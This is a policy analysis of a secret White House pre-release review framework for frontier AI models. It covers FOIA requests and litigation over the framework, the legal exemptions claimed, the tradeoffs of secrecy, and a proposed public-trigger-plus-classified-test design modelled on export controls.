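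Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to press reports that Protect Democracy cites, the framework covers closed-source models whose advanced capabilities might threaten national security, but it doesn't clearly define "closed-source" or "advanced capabilities". During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs every use.

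The framework reportedly excludes open models. This is an odd choice for safety, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't take back copies of an open one. Officials may have had a good reason, such as not wanting to slow American open developers while Chinese ones advance. The government hasn't explained the choice, so outsiders can't judge its reasoning.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework probably doesn't ban all such sharing, since the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version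 of Astra.

### The request for the framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the scheme's legal authority. It didn't ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. If an agency couldn't separate the secret parts of a document from the rest, the group asked it to describe how much of the document it couldn't release.

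The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a response by the end of the month. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks, so a slow answer would describe decisions that nobody could influence any more.

The two sides narrowed the request in a joint report to the court on 15 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement that month, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details from the government's letter and its index of the withheld records.

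| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials were already approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so at first they must have used some other criteria, or none that they had written down in final form.

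The government also cites the draft executive order as its record of the scheme's legal authority. Protect Democracy had asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, which the same order created as a clearinghouse for software flaws, but the government listed no document setting them out.

### Do the exemptions fit?

Exemption 1 covers national security records only if officials have properly classified them. The White House official's comment in August is hard to reconcile with the framework being classified, though the official may have been careless, or someone may have classified the framework afterwards. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, allows officials to classify a document after it has been requested, but only document by document and under a senior official's supervision. The order also forbids classifying documents to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

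If the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone at the company briefing should have had a security clearance. If it wasn't, the government needs to explain what changed. Classification is still the government's strongest ground for secrecy if it followed the proper procedure for it, because courts usually defer to officials about harm to national security.

Exemption 3 covers material that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the signs of cyber threats and the defensive measures that companies share with the government. The framework doesn't fit that description well because the government wrote it, and a customer list isn't obviously a sign of a cyber threat.

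Exemption 4 is a better fit for the names of trusted partners, which the government says it derived from companies' confidential customer lists. The exemption covers trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that federal courts in Washington don't treat customer lists as trade secrets, because they aren't part of making a product. The names could still qualify as confidential commercial information, since companies often keep their customers' names private. The government has a weaker case for withholding the number of partners it approved or the criteria it used.

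Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice, so it probably protects much of the draft executive order. The framework is different because it is final and officials have shown it to companies. The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that claim for a presidential directive on foreign aid because the Obama administration had distributed it widely within the government as settled policy.

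Two more rules limit all these claims. Since 2016, an agency has generally had to foresee actual harm from disclosure to withhold a record, even when an exemption applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) states that the office's response letters confirm it has considered foreseeable harm. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

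The government says it can't separate any releasable material from the rest of these 60 pages. That is hard to believe for the framework, since the executive order already describes its main steps and the index gives its title.

The FBI withheld less of a paper on a different subject, AI-generated political content, which the Cato Institute describes in *The FBI Built Secret AI “Election” Investigation Rules* (2026). The FBI released the paper in response to Cato's request for other election-security records. The bureau blacked out the most important sentence, which lists the "general triggers" for when agents may review such content, but released much of the surrounding text. Readers can therefore see the limits the FBI accepts and exactly where the missing rule belongs.

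There is no known court ruling on the withheld records, and no known release since 30 October.

### The case for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is convincing for the tests themselves. Hickok, who is otherwise critical of the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

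Suppose the NSA tests models on 50 attacks, ten of which use software flaws that nobody has fixed. Publishing the test would give attackers ten attacks that still work and show them which kinds of attack the NSA doesn't test.

The names of trusted partners are sensitive too, because an organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model is an obvious target for anyone who wants to steal the model. Companies might also stop giving the government their customer lists if they expected it to publish them.

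The method is also new. Tests of hacking ability become outdated quickly, so officials may need to change the threshold several times a year. A published figure could give companies false confidence that a model just below it was safe, or start a dispute every time officials changed it. Developers have the same problem, though, and several publish a new version of their framework when they change it.

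Secrecy can also prevent gaming, since the developer doesn't have the government's test. But this argument is weak for a voluntary scheme, because a company that wants to avoid a review can decline to take part instead of keeping its model's score below the threshold.

### Who bears the cost

A secret threshold makes releases harder to plan. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to give it to partners on 15 March. It asks the government on 1 March whether the model is covered and learns that it is. The government uses the full 30 days, so the partners get the model on 31 March, 16 days late. If the developer had known that the model would be covered, it could have offered the government an earlier version in February.

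The order does let a developer ask in advance whether a model is covered. That helps a large company with regular contacts in Washington more than a start-up that wasn't invited to the briefing. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried companies might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. If they didn't, secrecy would leave the government with fewer models to examine.

A tax authority can hide how it picks returns to audit because taxpayers have to file them anyway. The voluntary framework is different because a developer has to decide whether to come forward, and it can't do that sensibly without a rough idea of which models the government wants to see.

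Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that companies that have read the framework gain an advantage over those that haven't. She reports that groups on the left and right want the White House to publish it, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Being left out hurts those developers less than it might, because the framework reportedly excludes their models, but they have no way to prepare if that changes.

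Trusted-partner status, which the government grants by secret criteria, may be worth even more. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can find and fix its own flaws before attackers have the same tool, while a rival bank has to wait.

In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the public shouldn't trust the administration to be fair, given its record of pressuring companies. There is no public evidence that officials chose partners for political reasons. But outsiders couldn't tell an honest selection from a corrupt one, which is a good reason to publish the criteria whatever one thinks of this administration.

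The public also gets very little assurance that the reviews work. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a review took place. Outsiders know only what Altman, whose company made the model, has said about Astra's review. They don't know whether the NSA designated it as covered, how long the review took or what officials found.

They can't tell whether the agencies can do the job either. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

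The White House is more open about its separate voluntary accord with six technology companies. In December it announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord covers the companies' own controls, so an auditor hired under it wouldn't check how the NSA sets its threshold.

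### A public trigger and a classified test

Export controls suggest a compromise. BIS publishes the technical properties that subject a product to control, so a manufacturer can usually work out from a data sheet whether it needs a licence. Intelligence about particular buyers can stay classified, and the law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

The controls on AI chips show how this works. In October 2022, BIS covered chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated as

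score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is

312 × 16 = 4,992

The second condition was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, which the A100 also met. Nvidia then sold China a version called the A800, which had the same processing score but a transfer rate of only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence.

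Publishing the trigger had a real drawback, because Nvidia knew exactly which property to change. But outsiders could see the gap too, and BIS closed it a year later by dropping the transfer-rate condition. If the trigger had been secret, only officials could have noticed a badly chosen condition, and it might have lasted much longer.

BIS sometimes acts less openly, imposing a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022, about six weeks before it published the general rule. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic also applied to one company. An emergency can justify such an order, but a general rule should follow so that other developers know what might happen to them.

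A rule for covered frontier models could use the same division. All the entries here are invented.

| Part of the rule | Entry | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer should contact the government | The model scores at least 40% on a named public hacking test, run by a stated method | Public |
| What makes a model covered | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Public |
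| How the NSA checks this | The attacks, the target systems and the pass mark | Secret |
| Procedure | An answer within ten days, then access for up to 30 days | Public |
| Trusted partners | Criteria and the number approved and refused | Public |
| Trusted partners' names | The list for each model | Secret, at least until general release |

The 40% trigger works as a buffer. If ten models come out in a year and seven score below 40%, the developers of those seven know they can go ahead. The developers of the other three ask the government, which might decide that only one model is covered. The other two are delayed by up to ten days each, a modest wait for certainty.

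A foreign adversary would learn from this rule that the United States worries about models that can hack well-defended systems. The adversary probably knows that already, and OpenAI publishes a very similar description of its own Critical level. The wording would need to stay general, because a threshold that named a particular defence system could reveal that the system was weak.

The public test would also need to be replaced often. For example, GPT-6 Astra already gets full marks on ExploitBench, so that test can't distinguish it from a stronger model. Officials could announce each replacement and its new trigger a few months ahead.

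### What Britain publishes

A government can report results without revealing its tests, as the UK AI Security Institute has done. The institute reported that Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks far more often than OpenAI's previous model. Readers couldn't have learned this from the American review of Astra.

The British institute doesn't set a threshold for release, so its example doesn't settle whether a government should publish one. The institute also depends on companies' cooperation for early access, which may make it careful about what it publishes, and its simulations may not involve the kind of classified knowledge that the NSA may use. The NSA could still publish a one-page summary for each model with the broad type of test, the overall finding and whether the developer had to change anything.

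The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped issuing reports on particular AI systems. The centre has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A lack of staff may therefore explain some of the silence, but it wouldn't explain why officials withhold a framework they have already written.

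### Which legal duties apply to a voluntary scheme

FOIA applies to records that agencies hold, even if the scheme they describe is voluntary, and the order can't remove it. The government still has to justify each exemption it claims, and a judge can examine the documents in private. Hickok writes that the order leaves no way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests, and that may turn out to be true in practice.

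Courts have also developed a doctrine against secret law. In a 1975 case about the National Labor Relations Board, the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use Exemption 5 to hide their "working law", the rules and interpretations they actually apply. The government could reasonably argue that a voluntary framework isn't law for developers, who don't have to follow it. But officials apparently use the framework to decide which organisations get early access, and in that role it looks much more like working law. The doctrine doesn't override Exemption 1, so it wouldn't help if the framework is properly classified.

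FOIA separately requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies. They can't use an unpublished rule against someone who had no notice of it, unless an exemption covers the rule. A start-up that never saw the framework might rely on this if officials penalised it for not following the procedure, but a company that attended the August briefing couldn't, because it had been told about the procedure there.

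The duty to give reasons is weaker. Agencies normally have to explain briefly why they refuse a written request, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. But courts generally review only final decisions with legal consequences. An NSA decision that a model is "covered" may have no such consequences if the developer can ignore it. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

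The June directive had consequences, but it may have been even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. If BIS acted under that law, it had some of the weakest duties to explain its decision, even though the directive was the most forceful step the government has taken against an AI model.

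This also makes it harder to accept that the framework is purely voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it was a "de facto licensing regime". There is no evidence that BIS has threatened a company for declining a review, but a developer that remembers the ninety-minute deadline might not feel free to refuse.

| Duty | Does it apply to the voluntary framework? | Main limit |
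|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information law | Yes | The exemptions, especially for classified records |
| The doctrine against secret law | Arguably, where officials use the framework to make decisions | It doesn't override proper classification |
| Reasons and court review | Probably not, unless a decision has legal consequences | Export-control decisions are largely exempt |
| Reports to Congress | The order requires none | Congress can demand them, but they may be classified |

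As Hickok points out, the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The NSA must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it could argue that testing a commercial AI model isn't an intelligence activity.

Few of the known bills would change this. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy and require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill would give the government's testing a statutory basis, but it wouldn't require the NSA to publish its threshold.

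Other bills could prolong the secrecy by extending the 2015 information-sharing act, which the government cites under Exemption 3. The House's defence bill would extend the act for ten years, and a stopgap measure that the Senate passed in August would extend it to 11 December 2026.

The extension also gives Congress some bargaining power. A senior official admitted in July that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Congress could renew the act on condition that the White House publishes the unclassified parts of the framework and, each year, the number of models submitted, the number designated as covered, the length of each review, and the number of trusted partners approved and refused. So few companies build frontier models that readers could probably guess which ones the figures referred to. That would matter little for companies like OpenAI that have already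 announced their participation, and readers would learn nothing about the NSA's tests from the figures.
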